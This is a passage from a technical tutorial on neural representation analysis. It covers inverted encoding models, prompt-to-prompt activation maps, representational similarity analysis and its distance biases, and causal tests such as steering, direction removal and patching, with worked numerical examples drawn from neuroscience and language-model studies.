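Changing the contrast is a good test of this interpretation because V1 neurons keep nearly the same tuning width at high and low contrast. But in human V1, the recovered curves became broader at low contrast. Simulated neurons with a fixed tuning width produced the same broadening when their responses became weaker relative to the noise. Without noise, the method returned the channel shape the analyst chose, whatever the neurons' true tuning width.

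Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) responded in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning* that inferring the tuning of single neurons in this way has no unique solution. They defended the models as a way to compare population-level representations between tasks. Critics objected that the recovered curve depends on the chosen channels and so doesn't reconstruct the stimulus. Both sides accept that the curve's width doesn't measure single-neuron tuning. A narrower curve in B could come from less noise or a larger response.

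### Fitting the change between conditions

An analyst can fit the transformation directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) did this in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* for pairs of prompts such as "Are there people in this image?" and "How many people are in this image?" They used three language models and three vision-language models, with three sets of texts and three sets of images. For each input, they recorded the activation at the last prompt token in every layer under prompt A and prompt B.

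They then fitted five types of map from A to B. In each formula, x is an activation written as a row, and a and b are fixed vectors.

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | The same shift for every input |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | A rotation or reflection Q and one gain c |
| Axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | A separate gain for each axis, in the diagonal matrix D |
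| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Any linear mixing of the axes |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | A small neural network g |

They scored each map on inputs left out of the fitting:

R² = 1 − (squared distance left after the map) / (squared distance between A and B).

For example, if the squared distance starts at 100 and falls to 40 after translation and 30 after rotation with uniform scaling, translation explains 60% of the change and rotation with uniform scaling adds 10%. On average, translation explained the most, followed by the amounts added by the affine map and then by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map added the least.

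Translation explains most of the change in the activations but none of any change in probe performance. Adding the same vector to every activation adds the same number to every score, so it can't change the AUROC of any linear probe. The share of variance a map explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the map matters for decoding. The second map combines a uniform gain with a rotation, so an analyst who wants to separate gain from content should fit the scaling alone before allowing the rotation.

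Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the mapped activations had the geometry that prompt B's task requires. They calculated the distance between every pair of activations and correlated these distances with those expected from the labels. For the counting prompt, images with similar numbers of people should be close together. Translation and rotation with uniform scaling can't change the order of the distances. Axis-wise scaling improved the match with the labels, and the affine map was the first to nearly recover it. The nonlinear map did best, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on axis-wise scaling.

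The comparison between the affine and nonlinear maps has two limitations. The affine map used a ridge penalty of 1 at every layer, so the penalty was effectively weaker where activations were larger, which could account for some of the growth in the affine map's contribution at later layers. The nonlinear map had 512 hidden units, far fewer than the dimensions of the activations, so it couldn't reproduce every affine map. Its small advantage is therefore only weak evidence that the true relationship is close to affine, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe the nonlinear map's contribution to the variance as a lower bound.

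### Replacing the activation

To test whether the maps captured changes that affect the output, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model with prompt A, replaced the activation at the last prompt token in one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted the real activation from prompt B.

Some of the clearest examples start from a question unrelated to the image. When asked for the capital of France, LLaVA-OneVision answered "Paris" for every image. After translation, it answered "two" for the images shown. This suggests that a single shift can change which question the model appears to answer without adapting the answer to the image. After rotation with uniform scaling, the model's counts varied between images, and for five of the seven they matched the counts it gave with B's real activation. The affine map also matched on five.

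The activation under prompt A must have contained some information about the number of people, because the map was the same for every image. The rotation moved that information into directions that the later layers could use for counting. The rotation left all the relative distances unchanged, so an analysis based only on those distances would have missed a change that affected the answer.

Results differed between models. In some examples, Qwen3-VL still gave answers such as "yes, there are people" after translation, rotation or axis-wise scaling, and gave a count only after an affine or nonlinear map. Across all the models and datasets in this analysis, each more flexible map brought answers closer to those for prompt B.

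### When one feature grows

Suppose prompt B makes a network represent sentiment three times as strongly and leaves everything else the same. This is more than a uniform gain, because sentiment becomes more prominent relative to other features. Whether it is a change in gain or in content depends on which transformations the analyst counts as gain.

If sentiment affects only unit 1, the change multiplies that unit by 3, which is an axis-wise gain. If sentiment lies along the diagonal between two units, the same threefold boost is the matrix

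M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The matrix M, with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It also turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which scaling the two units separately cannot do. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's axis-wise map can't reproduce M either. That map rotates the activations and then scales each axis, so the columns of its matrix QD are always at right angles, while the columns of M have a dot product of 4. The affine map is the first of the five maps that can reproduce this boost.

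| What the analyst counts as gain | Boost along one unit | Boost along a diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for all units | Content | Content |
| A separate factor for each unit | Gain | Content |
| A separate factor along each of any set of perpendicular directions | Gain | Gain |

A separate gain for each neuron in a brain has a clear biological meaning. But a feature in the residual stream may lie along any direction, so it makes little sense to treat boosting it as a change in gain if it happens to line up with a coordinate and as a change in content otherwise.

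The claim determines which maps from A to B the analyst should allow. To test whether a feature has become more prominent, the analyst should allow only a uniform gain, so that a selective boost counts as support. To test whether B contains linearly readable information that A lacks, the analyst should allow any affine map, because an affine map can make information more prominent but can't add any.

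The transfer test works with either choice. The analyst fits the allowed map from A to B on the training inputs, without using the labels, and applies it to A's training activations. The analyst then trains a probe on the mapped activations and tests it as usual on held-out activations from B. If its AUROC reaches the ceiling, the allowed kind of gain can explain B's advantage. If it falls short, and more training data doesn't close the gap, B differs from A in a way that this kind of gain can't explain.

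## Similarity analysis and its choice of distance

The transfer test works only when both conditions come from the same units. An analyst can't apply a language-model probe to a brain recording, or to a second model of a different width, without knowing which units correspond. Matching the units directly is difficult and generally requires separate data, as *Representational geometry* explains. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the need to match units by comparing distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models.

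### From patterns to tables of distances

RSA has three steps:

1. Show the same stimuli to both systems and record one activity pattern per stimulus.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between every pair of patterns. The resulting table is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM.
3. Correlate the two tables, pair by pair. Researchers often use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances.

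One of the tables can also come from a hypothesis, for example with a distance of 0 between stimuli in the same category and 1 otherwise. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested the geometry of their counting prompt this way.

For example, suppose two systems with two units each respond to a horse, a mouse, a bus and a key. In both systems, unit 1 is at 2 for the animals and −2 for the objects. In system X, unit 2 is at 0.5 for the large things (horse and bus) and −0.5 for the small ones. In system Y, unit 2 is at 0.5 for the horse and the key and −0.5 for the other two. The squared distances are:

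| Pair | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, mouse | 1 | 1 |
| Bus, key | 1 | 1 |
| Horse, bus | 16 | 17 |
| Mouse, key | 16 | 17 |
| Horse, key | 17 | 16 |
| Mouse, bus | 17 | 16 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.994. The rank correlation is only 0.5, because 16 and 17 are swapped between the columns and ranking puts them as far apart as 1 and 16.

The correlation between two distance tables should exclude the distance from each stimulus to itself, which is zero in both. If two unrelated tables for ten stimuli have distances that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, including the ten zeros on each diagonal raises the correlation from 0 to 0.71. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) discusses this problem and notes that researchers rarely estimate proper diagonal values, which should show how reliable each pattern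 is.

The distances also aren't independent. A set of 720 images has 258,840 pairs, but noise in one image's pattern changes all 719 distances that involve that image. The analyst therefore has to resample or shuffle whole images, rather than individual distances, to find a confidence interval or a chance level.

### What a table of distances adds to a probe

A probe tests one labelled property, whereas a table of the distances between neural responses to each pair of stimuli covers every way of dividing the stimuli, as Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) show in *Representational models*. If the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions, the table determines how well a linear decoder with access to every unit could read any feature of those stimuli.

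For two classes of equal size, the squared distance between the class means is the sum of the squared distances between stimuli in different classes, minus the sum of the squared distances between stimuli in the same class, all divided by the square of the number of stimuli per class. In system X, this is (66 − 2)/4 = 16 for animals against objects and (36 − 32)/4 = 1 for large against small. For the split that puts the horse with the key, it is (34 − 34)/4 = 0. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the three splits have d′ values of 8, 2 and 0.

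RSA can therefore describe how strongly a system represents each feature relative to the others, without any labels. But the correlation between two tables is a single number, and the features with the largest distances dominate it. A probe for size could reach 84% accuracy in system X and only 50% in system Y, even though the correlation between their tables is 0.994.

The same thing can happen in trained networks. *Representation Biases* describes a small network that learned two yes-or-no classifications, one easy and one hard. Both had the same role in the last layer before the output, but features with similar roles there can account for very different amounts of the variance. A high RSA score may therefore mean only that two systems share their high-variance features.

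### What each distance ignores

The choice of distance determines which differences between patterns count. The Euclidean distance between the patterns (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 3), for example, is √(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.73. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns. The correlation distance is 1 minus their Pearson correlation across units, which equals the cosine distance after subtracting each pattern's mean.

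| Change | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| Double both patterns | 3.46 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| Double only the first | 5.83 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| Add 5 to every unit in both | 1.73 | 0.008 | 0.35 |
| Add 10 to the third unit in both | 1.73 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Cosine and correlation distances don't depend on the length of each pattern, so a uniform gain doesn't affect them. Raising every unit by the same amount reduces the angle between the patterns, and so the cosine distance, but it doesn't affect the correlation distance, which subtracts each pattern's mean. An addition that differs between units affects both distances, as the last row shows, but it doesn't affect the Euclidean distance if both patterns receive the same addition.

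Ignoring the mean may discard information. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte give the example of stimulus intensity, which a brain area might encode in its overall activity. They prefer Euclidean-type distances, partly because these don't depend on the resting baseline from which the researcher measures activity.

If a gain doubles all of one system's response patterns, all its Euclidean distances double, but their correlation with another system's table of distances stays the same. If the gain increases only the responses to high-contrast images, some distances grow more than others, and the correlation can change even though each image's pattern keeps its direction.

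The noise-normalised, or Mahalanobis, distance measures separation relative to the noise. Its square is

(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y),

where x and y are the two patterns and Σ is the noise covariance. This is the d′² of the best linear readout between the two stimuli. If the three units in the example have independent noise with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and the distance is 1.5. Doubling the responses while the noise stays fixed raises it to 3, and doubling the noise too brings it back to 1.5. Like d′, the Mahalanobis distance ignores any gain that multiplies signal and noise together.

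### Distances between identical patterns

Noise makes ordinary distances positive even when the true patterns are identical. The measured patterns differ by chance, and squaring turns every difference into a positive number. With P units that have independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared Euclidean distance is

true squared distance + 2Pσ².

For two identical patterns in 400 voxels with a noise variance of 1, the expected value is 800.

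If every pattern is equally noisy, the noise adds the same amount to all the squared distances and leaves their order unchanged. If some conditions have fewer trials, the noise changes the order by making those conditions appear further apart. For example, if a single trial has a noise variance of 1, the bias is 67 between two patterns that each average 12 trials and 267 between two that each average 3.

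Correlation distances have a related bias. Independent noise moves the measured correlation between patterns towards 0, so two similar patterns look less alike in a noisier region. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) note in *Representational structure or task structure?* that this makes distance tables hard to compare across brain regions.

Cross-validation removes the bias from the squared Mahalanobis distance. The researcher measures the difference between the two patterns in two separate parts of the data, A and B, and multiplies one by the other:

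d² = (x − y)_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)_B.

A true difference appears in both parts and contributes to the product. Noise that is independent between the parts is as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so its contribution averages zero, and so does the estimated distance between identical patterns. Suppose two identical patterns have measured differences of (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) in part A and (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4) in part B. The ordinary squared distances are 0.14 and 0.21. With Σ equal to the identity matrix, the cross-validated value is −0.06 − 0.02 + 0.04 = −0.04, since individual estimates can be negative.

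The cross-validated distance, often called crossnobis, has no ceiling, so *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* uses it to compare brain activity for different fingers, where decoding accuracy was already close to 100%. Cross-validation removes the bias from noise but not the effect of gain. If responses double and the noise stays fixed, the squared distance quadruples. A larger crossnobis distance in one condition is therefore as ambiguous as a larger d′.

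In a network without random components, distances between responses to single inputs don't have this bias. The bias returns when each pattern is an average over texts sampled from a category. The analyst can remove it by splitting each category's texts into two sets, computing the difference between category means in each set, and taking the dot product of the two differences.

### Similarity scores as agreement between readouts

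Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that several popular similarity scores have an interpretation in terms of linear readouts. Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of M stimuli, and subtract each unit's mean over the stimuli. Let z be a list of target values, one per stimulus. The readout weights for this task are

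w = (1/M) G⁻¹Xᵀz,

where G is a matrix that sets the penalty on the weights. A second system, Y, has its own weights v for the same targets. The agreement between the systems on the task is the inner product of their readouts, Xw and Yv.

Harvey and colleagues then averaged this agreement over random tasks. Different choices of G give different existing measures:

| Penalty matrix G | Resulting measure |
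|---|---|
| A multiple of the identity | Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) |
| The covariance of the activations | Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) |
| The covariance plus λ times the identity | GULP distance |

CKA and CCA divide by each system's agreement with itself, so identical systems score 1. The GULP distance is the average squared difference between the outputs of two ridge probes.

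CKA's penalty acts like a very strong ridge penalty, so high-variance directions count most. CCA corrects for variance and counts every direction equally. In the four-stimulus example, systems X and Y have a CKA of 0.996, but their average squared CCA correlation is 0.5 because they share one of their two dimensions. Multiplying all activations by the same factor changes neither score, and CCA is also unchanged by any other invertible linear transformation of the activations.

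The result depends on which tasks are averaged. Harvey and colleagues assume that the targets for different stimuli are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so the target for one photograph of a dog gives no information about the target for another. These tasks are more like control tasks with random labels than like recognizing animals. A high CKA means that two systems would agree on average about arbitrary labellings, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree about any particular property. An analyst interested in size can instead set z to the sizes of the stimuli. In the example, system Y's readout of size is then zero for every stimulus, so the agreement is zero.

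Procrustes distance is a stricter measure. The analyst rotates or reflects one system's cloud of patterns to bring it as close as possible to the other's, then measures the distance that remains. Let P be this distance and D the average squared difference between the two systems' readouts. If the analyst scales each cloud so that its squared lengths sum to 1, then

P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

Here R is the participation ratio, which measures over how many dimensions the systems' tables of inner products differ. It is the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the difference between the tables, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. At this scaling, R is at least 2.

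When P is small, the right-hand side is small too, so clouds with nearly the same shape must support similar readouts on average. The reverse holds only if R is small. If D is 0.04, for example, P² (which runs from 0 to 2) must be between 0.02 and 0.28 when R = 2, and between 0.59 and 1.41 when R = 50. Two systems can therefore have similar readouts on average but quite different shapes, if the difference is spread over many dimensions. Even when the Procrustes distance is small, readouts can differ on a single task. For systems X and Y, P² is only 0.12, though just one of them represents size.

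### Trained and untrained networks compared with V1

Some RSA studies have reported that untrained networks match the early visual area V1 as well as trained ones do, or better. If so, much of early vision might follow from a network's architecture without any learning. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, Leutenegger (2026) traces one such result, which he had reported himself, to how he had normalised the voxel responses.

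The study uses two fMRI datasets. In THINGS, three people each saw 720 images of different objects once. In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), eight people saw the same 515 photographs three times. Leutenegger trained the main network, a small image classifier, from five random starting points and compared it with untrained versions. For the RSA, he averaged each of the 32 channels in the network's first block over the whole image, calculated correlation distances between images, and compared the ranking of these distances with the ranking from V1.

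The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's, and the number of people for whom the untrained network scored higher. The NSD figures are for single presentations. Normalizing here means standardizing each voxel's responses.

| How the voxels were normalised | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +0.100 (3 of 3) | +0.116 (8 of 8) |
| Over all sessions together | +0.030 (3 of 3) | −0.012 (0 of 8) |
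| Within each session | +0.005 (3 of 3) | −0.012 (0 of 8) |

The original finding was the difference of +0.030, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.042. These differences are small in absolute terms, but the scores were also small. No network averaged above 0.053 in THINGS with the original normalisation.

In the last row of the table of distances, adding 10 to one unit in both patterns reduced the correlation distance from 0.35 to 0.01. Voxels' average responses can have a similar effect, because they form a profile that is present in the pattern for every image. In THINGS, all 720 images came from a single session for each person, so normalising over all sessions left that session's profile in the data. Subtracting it reduced the advantage from +0.030 to +0.005. In NSD, the presentations were spread over 30 sessions, so normalising over all of them was enough.

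With the profile left in, the distances depend mostly on how closely each image's pattern follows the profile. Leutenegger calls this the response amplitude. He built a second table from these amplitudes alone. In NSD, its rank correlation with V1's table of distances was 0.88 for unnormalised responses and 0.07 after normalising within sessions. The same calculation gave 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained network.

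The untrained network predicted the amplitudes in V1 about as well as the trained one, with correlations of 0.189 and 0.187. Its advantage arose because amplitude dominated both its table and V1's. When Leutenegger removed the amplitude structure from both tables, the difference in NSD fell from +0.116 to −0.009.

He also predicted each voxel's response from the network's features with ridge regression. A profile common to all images can't affect this test, because the regression fits a separate intercept for every voxel. The trained network predicted responses better than the untrained one in both datasets, whether the features were averaged over the whole image or over a grid of smaller regions. In NSD it did better for all eight people. With a 4 × 4 grid, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. A simple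 model using only the image's local brightness and contrast reached 0.417, so neither network is a strong model of V1.

The best evidence for the explanation is the result for unnormalised responses in NSD, which Leutenegger predicted before downloading those data. Much of the rest is exploratory, because he wrote the rules for later analyses after seeing earlier results, and 24 of his 88 predictions failed. The normalisation also doesn't explain everything in THINGS. With Euclidean distances, which a common profile doesn't affect, the untrained network was still ahead by 0.023 there under all three conventions, though it had no such advantage in NSD.

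In THINGS, the interval for the difference was entirely above zero for 5 of the 28 distinct combinations of distance and normalisation, entirely below zero for 9, and included zero for 14. An analyst who ran only one combination could therefore have reported either ranking. In NSD with normalisation within sessions, none of the 28 combinations favoured the untrained network.

Leutenegger recommends centring or normalising voxels within each session and reporting how much the ranking depends on this choice. But centring can make a correlation distance sensitive to gain again. Suppose a brain responds to a faint and a bright version of an image with the patterns (1, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 8), which have a correlation distance of 0. If these are the only two stimuli, subtracting their mean pattern leaves (−0.5, −1, −2) and (0.5, 1, 2). The correlation distance becomes 2, the largest possible value,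 so a difference in gain alone looks like a complete reversal of content. An analyst who wants to ignore gain should therefore check the result with both centred and uncentred patterns.

### Correlated features in the stimuli

Two systems that represent different features can also have similar tables if those features are correlated in the stimuli. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for deep neural networks (DNNs) that classify objects. Its simulations suggest that high RSA scores are easy to obtain and don't justify describing a network as a good model of human vision, as researchers often do. Networks described this way fail to account for most results from psychological experiments on vision.

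For example, suppose one system represents only an object's shape and another only its texture. There are two shapes and two textures, all equally common, and in each system the distance between two images is 0 if they share the feature it represents and 1 if they don't. If every round object is furry and every long object is shiny, their distance tables are identical and the RSA score is 1. If shape and texture correlate at r across a large set of images, the score is r². When 90% of the images follow the rule, r is 0.8 and the score is 0.64, although the systems represent no feature in common.

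Sahoo and colleagues' probe had the same problem with reasoning modes and source datasets, and the solution is similar. Dujmovic and colleagues recommend RSA studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. In the example, a researcher could make both round and long objects shiny as often as furry, which would bring the score close to zero. If the researcher can't change the stimuli, a regression on a distance table for the suspected feature can remove that feature's contribution to the score, but it can't separate two features that always occur together.

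### Similarity created by the order of events

In fMRI, the timing of an experiment can produce a structured table from noise alone. Cai and colleagues found this in recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. People saw overlapping pictures of faces and houses and made judgements about the one they were attending to. The task had 16 states, each of which could lead only to certain others. RSA appeared to show that the region grouped the states into three categories that matched these transitions.

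Cai and colleagues then ran the same analysis on random numbers. The resulting table explained 84% (±12 points) of the variance in the off-diagonal values of the table from the real data, so most of the apparent representation of the task had come from the analysis.

The cause is the regression that estimates a pattern for each condition. The fMRI signal peaks about six seconds after the neural activity, so the responses to successive events overlap, and the regression has to separate them. Let Z be the design matrix, whose columns are the expected time courses of the conditions, and let ε be the noise in the recording. The estimated patterns are then

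true patterns + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε.

Even if the noise is independent from moment to moment, with variance σ², the errors in the estimates have covariance σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹. For two conditions whose time courses have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, the errors have a correlation of −0.5. Two conditions that often follow each other therefore have correlated errors in every voxel, and RSA measures this correlation as a relation between their patterns.

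Cai and colleagues also found false structure when they skipped the regression and correlated the raw patterns from recordings of people at rest, treating the recordings as if the 16-state task had been running. The structure appeared because fMRI noise changes slowly, which makes patterns close in time resemble each other. Shared fluctuations can also make two brain regions' similarity tables look alike when both tables come from the same trials. Computing the two tables from separate trials avoids this.

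A researcher can reduce the bias by randomizing the order of conditions, or by comparing patterns only between separate scanning runs, where the noise is mostly independent. Some experiments allow neither, because the order is part of the task or the comparison has to stay within one run. For these, Cai and colleagues developed Bayesian RSA. It models the raw recording as signal plus noise that is correlated over time, and estimates the similarity between conditions directly by averaging over all the patterns that could have produced the data, without estimating each pattern. This greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it when the signal is very weak, so they also provide a cross-validation test to detect when the method has fitted noise.

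## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass every check on its data, fitting and correlates and still read information that the network never uses. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that what they call the decoder's dictum is false. The dictum holds that if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information.

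### The decoder's dictum

By a representation, Ritchie and colleagues mean an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of the information it carries. They reconstruct the argument for the dictum as follows:

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the stimulus or task.
2. If a population of neurons encodes something, there must be a way to decode it from their activity.
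3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear classifier works much as the brain does when it reads its own signals, since a single neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs.
5. Information that a linear classifier can decode is therefore probably in a usable format, and the activity probably represents it.

They object to step 4. The brain may compute weighted sums, but not necessarily the one the classifier found. A classifier will use any difference that separates the conditions, including differences the brain ignores.

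Their main examples come from V1. Researchers agree that V1 represents orientation, but they spent years disputing which signal the orientation decoders were using. Motion is a harder case for the dictum. Most cells in the motion area V5/MT+ encode the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half in V1. But in a 2009 fMRI study, decoding accuracy for motion was 86% in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+, so a researcher who went by accuracy would have wrongly picked V1 as the motion area. Later work traced the difference to a direction bias in the responses of areas V1 through V3 that V5/MT+ lacks.

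Low accuracy can mislead too. Single-neuron recordings show that the anterior face patches of the macaque brain strongly represent facial identity, but fMRI decoding of the same patches did not detect it.

Linking decoding to behaviour strengthens the evidence that the brain uses the decoded information. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people discriminated between shapes. The shape's category could be decoded from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex. In the lateral occipital cortex, however, decoding worked only on trials that people answered correctly, which suggests that their answers depended on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues argue that this is still not enough, because an area may carry information that correlates with behaviour but that other areas have to reformat before the brain can use it.

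One proposed test uses a psychological model to predict behaviour from how activity patterns are arranged. For example, signal detection theory implies that people should respond faster to stimuli that are far from the boundary between two categories. Two studies found that reaction times were shorter when the activity pattern was further from a linear classifier's boundary. This test is more demanding than measuring the classifier's accuracy, but it is still correlational, so an area that merely received a copy of the decision could pass it.

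### Why decoding is still evidence

Step 4 is easier to defend for an artificial network than for a brain. The next layer of a transformer computes weighted sums of the residual stream, after normalization, and the probe has access to the same units directly rather than through a scanner. If a linear probe succeeds, a single unit in the next layer could have read the same information. Some direct evidence comes from a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, cited by Belinkov, which found that the model's predictions tended to follow a property more when a probe could extract it more easily, as measured by description length.

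A probe's success is weaker evidence that a network uses a property when probes also often succeed on unused properties. Suppose the prior probability that the network uses a property is 50%, and a probe would succeed 95% of the time if it does. If probes succeed on only 20% of unused properties, success raises the probability of use to 83%. If they succeed on 80%, success raises it to only 54%. For simple properties, the true rate is probably closer to 80%, because probes often do well on untrained networks and on properties that training made useless.

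To learn more, the analyst has to change the activations and observe the output. There are four common ways to do this.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αw | A push along w can affect the output |
| Removing one direction | h − (w·h)w | The output depends on the component along w |
| Erasing all linear information | h minus its projection onto a subspace | The output depends on something in that subspace |
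| Patching | The activation from another input | This activation carries a difference that affects the output |

Researchers often call steering a test of sufficiency and removal a test of necessity. But as *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) points out, an effect at one layer under one kind of intervention doesn't identify the model's whole causal structure.

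### Removing one direction

Let w be the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. Removing it changes each activation to

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

The dot product w·h measures how far the activation extends along w, and the formula subtracts that component. Afterwards w·h′ is always 0, so the original probe gives every input the same score.

The formula also removes part of any signal whose direction is not at right angles to w. Suppose a network represents sentiment along w = (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8), and later layers read each property by taking the dot product with its direction. A formality of 5 contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the activation, which a later layer reads as 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Removing the sentiment direction changes (3, 4) to (0, 4), and the reading falls to 3.2. This removes the whole sentiment signal but also 36% of the formality signal (the square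 of the cosine between the two directions), so either loss could explain a change in the network's output.

In practice the probe may not find the sentiment direction exactly. Suppose the positive texts in the training data are also more formal, and the classes differ twice as much in formality as in sentiment. The difference between the class means is then

(1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

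Removing this direction takes away 65% of the sentiment signal and 91% of the formality signal. A network that relies on sentiment might still work using the remaining 35%, and a network that relies on formality would appear to need sentiment. Removal therefore has to eliminate all of the target property's signal and leave other properties intact, a requirement that *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) takes from Canby and colleagues.

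### Erasing all the linear information

Removal can also be incomplete because the network holds the same information in several places. *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example in which the property is y and the activation is h = (y, y). A probe may use only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The output will change if later layers use the first coordinate, but not if they use the second instead. Either way, the analyst hasn't found out whether the network needs y, because the activation still contains it.

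This happened in every case the study checked. On a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, the original probe was 100% accurate before the removal, and a new probe was 100% accurate afterwards. On a small Mamba network (a recurrent alternative to the transformer) trained on parity, the accuracies were 98.7% before and 98.8% after.

The study's remedy is iterative nullspace projection:

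1. Train a probe on the activations and remove its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
4. Remove all these directions while the network runs, and measure its performance on the task.
5. Remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

The study reports the loss of accuracy as a share of the network's advantage over chance. For example, a fall from 100% to 60% on a yes-or-no task is a loss of 80%. On two tasks, parity and permutation composition, removing a single direction reduced the advantage by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set of directions reduced it by 78% to 98% for nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 4%. The networks therefore did need the information, although removing a single direction had made it appear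 that they did not.

Removing too large a subspace can harm the network even if the directions are random. In the bracket task, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in a 128-dimensional space, and removing 100 random directions reduced performance by between 31% and 64%. The comparison is more informative with 32 directions, where the transformer's performance fell by 83% when the probe's directions were removed and by 4% when random ones were. In larger pretrained models, the procedure usually reached its limit of 256 directions before the probes fell to chance accuracy, so the erasure was incomplete.

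A quicker method for a yes-or-no property is to remove the direction that joins the two class means. The means then coincide, and the best-fitting logistic probe has zero weights, as it did after the reasoning-mode study residualised its activations. In the example h = (y, y), the means differ along (1, 1), and removing that direction removes all of y. The probe's own weight vector usually points in a different direction because it also depends on the variation within each class. The means will coincide only approximately on new data, so it is still worth training a new probe to check. This method also removes any nuisance variable that lies along the same direction.

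Even complete linear erasure can leave nonlinear information, such as whether two coordinates have the same sign, and a later layer may be able to use it. *Refit the Probe* describes one parity network in which removing 23 directions lowered the probe's accuracy to 51.4% but did not hurt the network's performance. This result is hard to explain because the directions were removed at the last of four layers, where little computation remained to recover the answer from nonlinear information. Later layers can also sometimes rebuild a property from other token positions, which is a reason to remove a direction at every layer.

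### Why steering proves less than it seems to

A direction that is only weakly correlated with the one the network uses can still steer the output. Suppose the output depends on u·h, where u is the unit vector that the network uses. Adding αw to h changes u·h by α(u·w). If the cosine between u and w is 0.1, and u·h has to rise by 2 to change the answer, then α = 20 is enough. The effect also grows steadily with α, which looks like good evidence that w controls the output. But if activations normally vary along w with a standard deviation of 1, adding 20w moves them far outside their normal range.

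Random directions of the same length are a necessary control, but they don't solve this problem. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between u and a random direction is typically about 1/64. The same push along a random direction would change u·h by only about 0.3, so steering along w would easily have the larger effect. The analyst also needs to steer along nuisance directions of matched length, such as the difference between the mean activations for long and short texts. If steering along this text-length direction has as large an effect as steering along w, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the effect to the labelled property.

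The analyst should try many random directions, since five of 20 did at least as well as the chosen one in the reasoning-mode study. Reporting α in standard deviations along w also helps readers judge how extreme the push was.

Control directions for removal should match w in variance, since removing a direction along which activations hardly vary changes almost nothing. *Refit the Probe* used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Removing any one of them reduced the network's advantage over chance by at most 0.4%.

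Steering may also change unintended properties. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They steered features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Steering a feature often changed several of the four concepts, even though most features correlated with only one. On average, the change in the target concept was 0.25 to 0.84 times the sum of the changes in the values of the other concepts.

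Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features can't explain the result. But Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its largest normal activation, and a value that extreme may have caused some of the side effects.

### Patching between inputs

In patching, the researcher runs the network on inputs A and B and copies an activation from B's run into A's. The effect is usually measured as the share of the difference between the two outputs that the patch transfers. The inserted activation is one that the network really produces, which avoids the problem of extreme pushes. (The maps fitted between two prompts in the previous experiments on prompting are a variant of this method.)

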